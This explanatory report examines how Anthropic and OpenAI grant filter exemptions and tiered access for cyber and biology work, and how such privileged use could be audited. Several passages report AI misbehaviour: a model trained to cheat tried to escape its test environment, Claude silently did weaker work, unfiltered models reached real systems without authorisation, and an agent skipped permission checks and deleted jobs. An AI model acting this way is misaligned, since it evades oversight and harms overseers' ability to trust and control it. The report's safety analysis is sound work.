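*Asymmetry by Design* turns the same reasoning into a cybersecurity policy. It recommends that a developer first assess what a model can do, then decide what it wants defenders to achieve, and only then choose who gets access and how. It describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

- **Promote access** suits models with modest abilities. The developer makes the model widely available and helps defenders adopt it, for example with subsidies or early access for start-ups that protect critical infrastructure.
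- **Manage access** suits models of medium risk. The developer vets users and controls which abilities each can use. For example, it might let a large number of security researchers generate exploits under monitoring.
- **Deny by default** suits the most dangerous models. Only a few selected defenders get in, after rigorous checks. In one proposed scheme, a government or company runs the model itself, uses it to attack other organisations' systems with their consent, and tells them what it found.

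A developer can use different approaches for different defenders, depending on how important each one is and how securely it could use the model. These two criteria often conflict. A small hospital may be vital to its town but have nobody who can keep an access key safe, so a strict check will reject it. Having an expert operator do the testing avoids this problem, because the hospital receives the findings without handling the model.

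The authors also insist that defenders should have some advantage under every approach, even the strictest. Otherwise, attackers who steal a model or build their own could gain on defenders who obey the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI now use all three approaches: they give away credits for public models, vet people for fuller answers, and reserve the most dangerous abilities for a small group.

### Anthropic's programmes

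By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some customers from its classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A customer needed a legitimate business reason, and staff checked by hand whether the organisation was genuine, complied with Anthropic's policies and protected its information. The exemption covered the classifiers, so the model's own refusal training presumably stayed in place.

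The nearest equivalent for biologists today is the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic had enrolled the program's first participants by September 2026. Members still face the usual filters on other subjects.

Project Glasswing, by contrast, began with organisations that Anthropic had picked. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in credits for the whole group. The organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries and had to meet strict security requirements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026). Members don't need fresh approval for current models when they move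 into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program.

The Cyber Verification Program started in spring 2026 with a single level of access, for Opus and Sonnet models only. Cycode, a security company that joined, said Anthropic could lift its blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting a vulnerability, but never its blocks on ransomware or mass data theft. In October, Anthropic added Mythos and split access into three tiers. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's two as of December 2026.

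| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, description of work, account security | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
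| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Review with the US government, proof that the middle tier isn't enough | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Identity and intended use, plus a physical security key for individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, patch validation |
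| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Business and enterprise organisations | Separate approval, and a further one for the newest cyber model | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |

Applicants for the middle tier must provide the most evidence of their track record. A testing firm can qualify by showing a recent public credit for discovering a flaw, or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

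In every tier, Anthropic keeps its biology filters on and prohibits election interference, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also normally retains members' data to look for misuse. Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs a second approval to use the model for clients, who may receive finished work but may not prompt the model.

### OpenAI's programmes

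OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The programme was meant to make filters interrupt legitimate security work less often. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only group. The rules still prohibited everyone from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission.

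In April OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) also lists 17 organisations that had joined the wider programme. The company's November list of models for approved users doesn't include GPT-5.4-Cyber. It starts with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it marks for retirement in February 2027.

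Trusted Access for Cyber became part of Daybreak, a set of security products that OpenAI launched in May. In August OpenAI divided the access into Blue and Red. Blue removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main general model, but left the model's refusal training in place. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often each version answered advanced requests, such as for exploit chains or ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with all its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference for the riskiest requests because the model itself still refused. The test included only hard cases, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday work such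 as malware analysis.

In December, Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard filters unless the organisation has Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. The setting is off until an administrator enables it, and users of OpenAI's Codex app must also switch it on. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not give customers their access. Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

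#### GPT-Rosalind and biology

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported that only vetted companies in the United States, including Amgen and Moderna, could use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two current tiers of access. The Discovery tier supports everyday science, such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, and has its own biology filters and closer monitoring. The Research tier supports frontier biology and includes the newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. OpenAI doesn't list which requests each tier's filters block. Companies need a business agreement with OpenAI and a review of their identity and intended research. University laboratories without such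 an agreement can apply through an academic plan, but only in the United States.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a separate programme for its general models. An organisation must show that its research fits its institutional mission, and may use the access only for approved purposes such as vaccine development or public health. It must also name someone to watch for insider threats, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. These duties partly address the worry about honest organisations with dishonest employees, because a laboratory's managers can see what happens inside it and OpenAI can't.

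### What the admitted organisations achieved

Glasswing provides most of the evidence. In its first month or so, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

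These results are impressive, but they don't show the effect of having fewer filters. Glasswing gave its members a stronger model as well as permission to use it for security work, and Mozilla compared two models of different ability. The figures also come from Anthropic and its partners, with no comparison group of similar companies that had only public models.

OpenAI's August tests come closer to separating the two effects because they compare GPT-5.6-Cyber with the general model it came from. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model, was better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at finding new flaws. But it did worse at finding and reporting vulnerabilities when given an open-ended prompt, probably because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access also did better on a harder exploit test with the standard limit on turns. A defender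 who moves from Blue to Red therefore gets more answers, but the quality of the work doesn't always improve.

Repairs lagged far behind discoveries. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 flaws reported and 97 confirmed as patched. Many of the reports were recent, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true patch rate was probably higher. But several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Admitting more people who can find flaws would have done little for these maintainers, who needed help with repairs.

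### Who gets left out

The organisations with the earliest access were mostly large and rich. Eight of the 17 that OpenAI named in April are big American banks or investment firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company with a government affairs office can lobby more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software.

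Independent researchers can now apply to both companies, but only for the lowest tier, which on OpenAI's newest models has the same filters everyone else gets. A public track record seems to help. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked in the morning and approved within three hours, and suggests that Anthropic's early members tended to have published work and a link to a known organisation. This impression comes from a small number of cases, but it fits the evidence now requested from middle-tier applicants.

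A check can look accurate overall and still wrongly reject a large share of such people. In the invented example above, the company wrongly rejects 995 of 9,950 honest applicants. Suppose 9,000 of the honest applicants work for established firms and 950 work alone. If the check rejects 5% of those at firms, it must reject 57% of those who work alone to reach the same total.

Access also depends on where users are. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) asks who defines a "legitimate" user, and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions. When Anthropic assesses an organisation, it considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over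 its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

An honest company may have no lawful way to refuse its government, and a researcher can't remove that risk of compulsion by producing better documents. A rule based on this risk can exclude every defender in a country, including those who protect its hospitals from the same government's hackers.

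People without this access still benefit from some of the work. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser is safer. The benefit is smallest for software that no privileged user has a reason to examine, such as a payroll system used only by one country's schools. Secrecy can reduce the benefit further. Anthropic at first required Glasswing members to keep their discoveries confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the company changed the rule after critics warned that smaller organisations could remain exposed. Members may now share findings if they follow responsible disclosure practices.

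Both companies also fund those with fewer resources. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for defenders in February, and Anthropic committed $35 million in August for work on open-source security. Another Anthropic programme, separate from Glasswing, supports state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, but StateScoop reports that its credits are for publicly available models and products. A large bank can therefore get a less filtered model than a town's water authority, which gets cheaper use of a filtered one.

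That arrangement is defensible for a water authority with no security staff, which would gain more from a tool that writes patches than from a model that writes exploits. It is harder to defend for a skilled independent researcher. Based on the arithmetic, companies should probably grant access generously in the lowest tier, where an attacker gains least and each wrongly rejected defender is a relatively large loss. For the higher tiers, a company could let an accredited university or security association vouch for skilled people without a firm's backing, and hold it responsible for those it recommends.

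## Staff, contractors and testers who work with filters off

Employees, contractors and outside testers get fuller answers because of the work they do, and the developer may never assess them individually, whereas security firms and laboratories have to apply for that access.

### Why developers keep unfiltered versions

A developer needs to know what its model could do for someone who got past the filters or stole the weights. Testing a filtered model can't show this, because a refusal is scored the same as a failure. Fable 5's cyber filters flagged nearly every attempt at the Chrome tests described earlier, so anyone who tested only Fable 5 would have badly underestimated the model's abilities.

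Developers also need unfiltered answers to build the filters. A classifier learns from examples of exchanges it should block, and a person or a model has to write those examples. To test the finished classifier, the developer can compare what attackers extract with what a helpful-only model provides without refusing, as Anthropic did in 2025.

Developers also turn filters off to collect training data. Contractors talk to a model and rate its answers, and the developer uses their ratings to adjust the model's weights. Some contractors are red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can train the model not to give them. If a classifier blocked every bad answer before contractors saw it, they would have no bad answers to rate.

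Some safety research requires a model that behaves badly. In 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 practice environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy its grader. A filter that stopped the model at the first harmful step would have hidden most of this behaviour.

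Filters also interrupt ordinary work. Fable 5's public filters cover the development of advanced AI, which is many Anthropic employees' full-time work. The company also uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the closed computing environments where it runs tests, and a cyber filter could easily misclassify this as an attack.

Refusal training can also lead a model to hold back without saying so. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act in ways its developer would object to. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and it didn't make this clear. Staff found out three days later, when they reviewed the notebook by hand. thezvi sympathizes somewhat with Claude's reluctance but argues that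 it should have refused openly. A helpful-only model is less likely to hold back, though Anthropic's have occasionally done so.

### Could most staff manage with a model that refuses?

These are good reasons to give some people unfiltered access for some tasks, but they don't show that every employee needs a model that will do anything. An alternative came up in discussion of a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power. A company could train useful internal models that still refuse some things, and make helpful-only versions just for tests.

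The proposal matches what most employees need. Programming goes on all year and doesn't require instructions for making a nerve agent, while dangerous-capability tests occupy a small team for a limited time. The customer programmes also show that a company can relax its cyber filters for a group of users while leaving the biology filters on.

But the company would have to decide what the internal model should refuse. A model that refused to help make other models misbehave would have been of little use in the cheating experiment. Silent refusals are worse, because researchers may draw conclusions from work the model didn't do properly. Staff would also lose time to false alarms, and the company would have another version to train and test.

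So the proposal suits subjects far from a developer's own business, such as pathogens, much better than it suits AI research. In biology, the few employees who test for dangerous capabilities could use a separate version, and hardly anyone else would notice the difference.

### Anthropic's contractor exemption

Anthropic was already planning for exemptions from its filters in October 2024. That month's entry in the public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, describes a future system with four layers of protection (Anthropic, 2026). The first would be access controls. Before adjusting the filters for a partner, for example to allow safety testing, Anthropic would assess the partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the work. The company called this vetting a "compensating control" because it would make up for weaker filtering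 of the answers. The other layers were real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that review conversations afterwards, and a process for detecting and responding to jailbreaks.

In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they did not screen its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. The company disclosed this in a Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had this unscreened access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with a model rather than rate a fixed set of answers.

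#### How it happened

The cause was a flag, a marker attached to a request that determines how the system handles it. This flag stopped the classifiers from blocking. It was meant only for internal use, but traffic from the contractors' platforms also carried it.

The flag also switched off logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anyone looking for a dangerous conversation later would have had to go back to the raw transcripts. This one setting therefore disabled the real-time classifiers described in the 2024 plan and left no input for the plan's slower reviews.

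The remaining safeguard was vetting, which outside vendors carried out. Anthropic concedes that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning individuals or small groups with limited resources who might seek a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic adds that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

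While the gap was open, Anthropic published a risk assessment that overlooked it. The February *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections. Anthropic did vet customers this way, but it later admitted that the assessment had not considered the human feedback platforms.

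Exempting all requests from a particular source, whoever wrote them, is convenient while only employees use that source, but it becomes dangerous when someone connects a new group of people to the same system. None of the 50,000 contractors had to apply for an exemption, so no one at Anthropic had an application to question.

#### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic teams working on the same systems and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual use.

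The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is plausible, because few chatbot raters want to build a weapon, and any who did would first have had to discover that the filters were off.

But the review was least thorough for red-teaming, where an attacker could have hidden most easily. Red-teamers ask harmful questions as part of their job, so an attacker among them would have looked much like a diligent colleague. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If ten of the 378 had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Sonnet 5 could also have missed an attacker who split a project into harmless-looking questions.

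Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere in its systems. thezvi shares this concern and would suspect that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may have found a way to bypass them without a jailbreak.

The gap ended in April 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this change a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. By mid-August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own filters, according to The Next Web. Other developers also train models on human ratings, so their silence is only weak evidence that they have avoided the problem.

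#### The stolen access key

In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests directly to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use.

The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no model weights or customer data. thezvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't making weapons, and worries more that someone could have used the answers to train a rival model.

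Both problems involved the same platforms, and the classifier gap ended in the month of the tip, so one investigation may have led to the other. The stolen key also shows why it matters to keep on any filters that are irrelevant to a user's work. Vetting offers little protection once someone reaches a model without approval, which leaves only the filters.

### What employees may use

Under Anthropic's October 2024 plan, an employee who wanted access to model weights would need a hardware security device, a stated justification and a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. The plan listed no comparable requirements for an employee who only wanted answers with the filters off. Weights are more valuable to a thief, but someone who can question an unfiltered model for a year has little need to steal them.

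In spring 2026 Anthropic reassigned staff to strengthen its security, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. At the end of August it announced that it was also building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than its new safety measures. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer.

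The August Risk Report describes an accident in which, as with the contractors' flag, an old setting gave more freedom than anyone had decided to give. As thezvi recounts it, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the new agents to skip the usual permission checks. Staff noticed only when an agent deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by mistake.

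The planned controls address accidental misuse, so an employee permitted to use an unfiltered model for one purpose could still deliberately use it for another.

Anthropic now also holds a formal review before its staff start using a new model. This review is much shorter than the one before a public release. It consists mostly of discussions among senior people and others responsible for the decision, and has to rely largely on tests of earlier versions of the model. thezvi welcomes the practice but argues that the main review should perhaps happen at this stage, since internal use may be more dangerous than public release.

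Outsiders occasionally get to examine how companies use AI internally. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns the risk that agents inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes, rather than the risk that employees might misuse the agents. To assess either risk, an evaluator needs to know what the staff are running.

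### Models that only insiders use

Employees may also have access to models that nobody outside the company can use, with or without filters. Anthropic's August report describes two. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic doesn't expect to use it widely even internally. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company has no plan to release Model 2 but is not slowing development broadly.

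It isn't clear how much of an advantage Model 2 gives Anthropic's staff. On the company's general index of capability, it scores only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with wide error bars. thezvi equates this gap to about a month of progress, but suspects that the gap understates the model's value for internal work. On CoBench, which tests whether models can diagnose problems Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

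Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, but Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview reliably solves, so the comparison is biased in Model 2's favor.

Model 2 has not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. The company began with a limited internal deployment in places with better controls. thezvi sees several good reasons to keep the model internal: it may specialise in Anthropic's own tasks, be too dangerous to release, or help competitors move faster if released.

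Access to Model 2 is not strictly differential access to outputs, because the public has no filtered version of it. But access to a private model and access to unfiltered answers tend to go together. A company that never intends to sell a model has less reason to build and test public filters for it, so the staff who use it may get both a stronger model and fewer restrictions.

### Conditions for outside testers

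Outside testers need unfiltered models for the same reason the developer's own staff do. In summer 2026, several of their tests went wrong. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, deliberately run without cyber filters, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that the environment was offline. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

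Anthropic later found a fourth incident with the same partner. One of the four happened in January but went unnoticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

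No tester had asked for these attacks. A cyber filter would probably have interrupted at least some of them, because it responds to signs of an attack whether the user or the model initiated it. Someone who turns a filter off to study what a model can do therefore also loses some protection against the model's mistakes.

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber filters to commit to a set of practices:

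- The test runs in a hardened sandbox that by default can connect only to the model. The tester keeps access keys outside it and checks the arrangement before each evaluation.
- Before the real test begins, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that the task is possible, because a model facing an impossible task often looks for ways around it.
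- The prompt says which targets and actions are allowed. It phrases limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), since a factual claim about the environment may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond its limits.

Anthropic follows the same practices internally. The practices don't apply to customers who use models with the usual filters, such as Fable 5. At the end of August, the company was still writing companion practices for partners that use Mythos 5 without cyber filters, although some of these partners had been using it since June.

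The practices are sensible, and most address a specific failure from the summer. But they concern containment and do little to stop a tester's employee from asking for something unrelated to the test. They also depend on each tester to carry them out. In the incidents disclosed in July, Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment, which its partner got wrong.

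### Researchers who meet the filters that insiders avoid

Many safety researchers outside the companies have no exemption from the filters. In mid-2026 some of them complained that filters were blocking their work while the developers' employees, who often study the same questions, could use the models freely.

One group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems complained that cyber filters had become a huge problem, even on Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher at Forethought, whose work involved strategy and reviewing documents, was blocked fairly often in about the first five days of using Fable 5. Another user reported refusals of any request that involved training a model from scratch, even a toy one, and suspected that the filters had more to do with competition than safety.

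Other users did not have this problem. One researcher used Fable 5 to study the inner workings of small models such as GPT-2 for about two million tokens without being blocked, keeping the wording carefully neutral. Some blocks may have had causes that users didn't recognise. When one person asked about unusual designs for AI systems, the filter triggered as the model began to describe spiking neural networks, which imitate nerve cells, so a biology classifier may have been responsible.

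These reports are scattered, and nobody has measured how much research the filters prevent. But Anthropic's once-hidden safeguard on AI development also had a drawback that such reports can't show. One researcher stopped using Fable 5 for this kind of work for fear that even answers without a visible refusal were deliberately poor.

A blocked security researcher or biologist could apply to a verification programme, but people who studied AI itself knew of no equivalent for the filters on AI development. The gap is awkward because outsiders need the abilities those filters restrict to check a company's claims about AI research.

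#### Which evaluators have unfiltered access

Evaluators have the strongest claim to an exemption, and a European code of practice says developers should give them the model versions with the fewest filters. In practice, their access varies by company and by filter.

| Evaluator | Access they or the developer have described |
|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol without filters, for an evaluation before release. In mid-2026 it had made no public statement about Fable 5. |
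| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | In mid-2026, no access to Fable 5 without the strict filters on AI development |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 without cyber filters |

A METR staff member said that working under Fable 5's filters all the time would seriously hamper METR's measurements of AI research ability. METR keeps editorial control over what it publishes, and usually describes its access when it publishes an evaluation. Until it does, the public doesn't know whether METR can test a released model properly.

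Some people defended this discretion, partly because an evaluator known to have special access might attract unwanted attention. Others thought an evaluator should always be free to say when filters prevent it from doing its job. Secrecy about cyber or biology access might protect the evaluator from thieves, but whom secrecy protects is less clear when an evaluator would reveal only that it has no exemption from the filters on AI development.

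#### How much of the gap is due to filters?

Filters are only part of the gap in model access between insiders and outsiders. For example, an exemption from Fable 5's filters would not give an outside researcher access to Model 2. One advocate of equal access ranks five causes of the gap, from most to least serious: models that companies never release, delays before release, filters, prices and rate limits, and insiders' better tools for adapting models. The advocate thinks filters probably won't matter much overall, but could become one of the biggest obstacles within a year.

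The access an outsider needs also depends on the work. Someone who uses a model to write code or analyse data mainly needs the strongest model, with few interruptions. Someone who studies the model itself may need to train it further, inspect its internal calculations or write the beginning of its answer. Removing a classifier helps with coding and data analysis but does not provide these other kinds of access.

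Developers have reason to be cautious, because each additional organisation is another place where a key can leak, and further training can remove a model's refusals. But the number of outsiders with access needn't be large. One researcher argued that if there were only a fifth as many of them as employees who already have access, a company could keep the added risk very small. Evaluators and safety groups together would also be far fewer than the 50,000 contractors.

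As companies grow and their models become more dangerous, they will also have reason to rely less on their employees' honesty. They could give staff access through systems that limit the harm even if someone steals an employee's account. A company that has built such a system can let outside evaluators use it at much less risk.

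## Accountability for privileged use

Even with a carefully designed access system, someone will eventually receive a permission they shouldn't have or misuse a legitimate one. Someone then has to explain what happened, and the explanation is of little use unless the person who hears it can act on it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, court, auditor or parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

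Bovens treats possible consequences as essential to accountability, because without them the actor is only supplying information. The consequences needn't be formal punishments. Many ombudsmen can't penalise anyone but can be very effective at getting wrongs put right, and an audit office can expose waste for parliament to act on. Publishing information isn't enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it. A system card that gave the number of accounts with filters off would be useful to readers, but they couldn't make the company justify any of the exemptions.

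Accountability also differs from control. Controls such as rules, permissions, filters and identity checks direct conduct in advance, while accountability means reviewing that conduct afterwards. A company can have strict controls but little accountability if nobody reviews the decisions of the staff who run them. In Anthropic's contractor case, a reviewer would have had few records to examine, because the flag that disabled the classifiers also switched off the logging.

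### Granting, using and refusing access

Someone may have to justify granting, using, refusing or withdrawing an exemption. A careless grant or a misuse endangers strangers, who usually have no way of knowing about it, whereas a wrong refusal harms the applicant, who knows at once and wants to contest it. The table sets out what accountability requires in each case.

| Element | Granting an exemption | Using it | Refusing or withdrawing it |
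|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | The employee who approved it | The user, through an account that nobody shares | The employee who decided |
| Stated purpose | Why this user needs these answers | The project or test that the session belongs to | The reason, in enough detail to contest |
| Scope and end date | Which filters and models, and until when | The approved subjects or targets | What the user loses, and when they can reapply |
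| Log the user can't alter | Every change to the permission | Who asked what, when, and with which filters off | The evidence behind the decision |
| Outside review | Someone who doesn't report to the requester's manager | Someone outside the user's chain of command | Someone who took no part in the decision |
| Sanctions | Loss of the power to approve | Loss of access, dismissal or prosecution | Restored access, and a penalty for bad faith |
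| Appeal | For staff who object to the grant | For a user accused of misuse | For the applicant or former user |

A reviewer can compare the log with the stated purpose. A request for an exploit looks the same whether or not it is part of the user's job, so the reviewer can't judge it without knowing what the job was. An end date ensures that an exemption expires even if everyone has forgotten it.

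Names matter because large organisations lose track of who decided what, which Bovens discusses as "the problem of many hands". Several people shape a decision, and some of them leave before anyone sees the result. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last option the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to work out who did what.

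The people whose use is logged should not be able to alter the log. Engineers who maintain a system can often edit its records, so the system should immediately copy each entry to a store that another team runs and that accepts only additions.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can both misuse it and hide the misuse. The person who requests a filter exemption shouldn't approve it, and neither the requester nor the approver should control the log.

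Two-person approval applies this idea to a single decision. Suppose, for illustration, that one approver accepts 10% of bad requests. Two approvers who judge independently would both accept only 1%. But if the second copies the first half the time, the figure rises to 5.5%, and half the benefit is lost. The second approver should therefore belong to another team and see the evidence before hearing the first one's opinion.

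Requiring a second approver delays access. A hospital under attack may need help at night, when the second approver is asleep. A company could let one person grant access for 24 hours, after which it expires unless a colleague confirms it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI provide

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, including the public Fable 5, for 30 days. The rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applied on every platform that offered the models, including other companies' cloud services. Anthropic promised to use the data only for safety, log every time a person looked at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* adds that only a limited group of approved reviewers can see flagged data, that their tools prevent them from exporting it, and that nobody can alter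 the record of their access.

Anthropic can use the stored conversations to examine what customers did, and the access log makes it possible to check what Anthropic's reviewers did with those conversations. Anthropic presented the policy as a change to how it handles business customers' data, so the policy doesn't establish what records the company keeps when its own staff use a model with filters off.

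Keeping conversations for 30 days lets a company catch an attack in progress, but some misuse takes longer to discover. Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of the incidents in which Claude broke out of a partner's test, and could do so only because the transcripts still existed. A company could delete conversations after 30 days but keep a shorter record for several years, listing the account, the time, which filters were off and any alarms. Investigators could start from this record, though it wouldn't show what the user asked.

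OpenAI's June 2026 terms for Trusted Access for Cyber mostly cover who may use the access and how. Only approved internal users may have it, and a customer may not resell it, build it into a product or pass it to outsiders. The customer should also reserve a separate workspace for internal security work. This helps with accountability as well as security, because an investigator would struggle to attribute a suspicious request if the firm's customers used the same workspace. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers, but OpenAI treats that as a separate arrangement, so a customer could in principle have both.

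#### Revocation and appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic explain how to get access in far more detail than how they might withdraw it. If a filter unexpectedly blocks an approved OpenAI user, the user can contest that decision by sending support the message, the time and a redacted description of the task. Neither OpenAI's June terms nor Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5 includes a procedure for withdrawing access or an appeal for rejected applicants.

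Rejected applicants can often apply again, but a new application doesn't require anyone to decide whether the first decision was wrong. They may also not know what to correct, since one of OpenAI's criteria is how much they can strengthen the wider cybersecurity community.

The companies have some reason to be vague. If a reviewer explains which document looked forged, a criminal will bring a better one next time. The companies also need to be able to suspend an account immediately if someone may have stolen it. Neither point rules out an appeal. A company could suspend the account first and explain later, and give an independent reviewer the full reasons and the applicant a summary.

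### Confidential work

Many customers objected to the 30-day rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned that it overrode contracts promising zero retention, with no way to opt out. JetStream Security pointed to medical records and lawyer-client communications, which Anthropic's staff might read if the system flagged a conversation for serious harm. Security firms' conversations may also describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which would make a store of them valuable to attackers.

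The objection is strongest for customers who have no special access. A law firm that uses Fable 5 to summarise contracts gets the filtered model but had to accept the same data retention as a firm that writes exploits with Mythos 5. Privileged users have asked for answers that could hurt other people, so it seems fair to require a record of their use in return.

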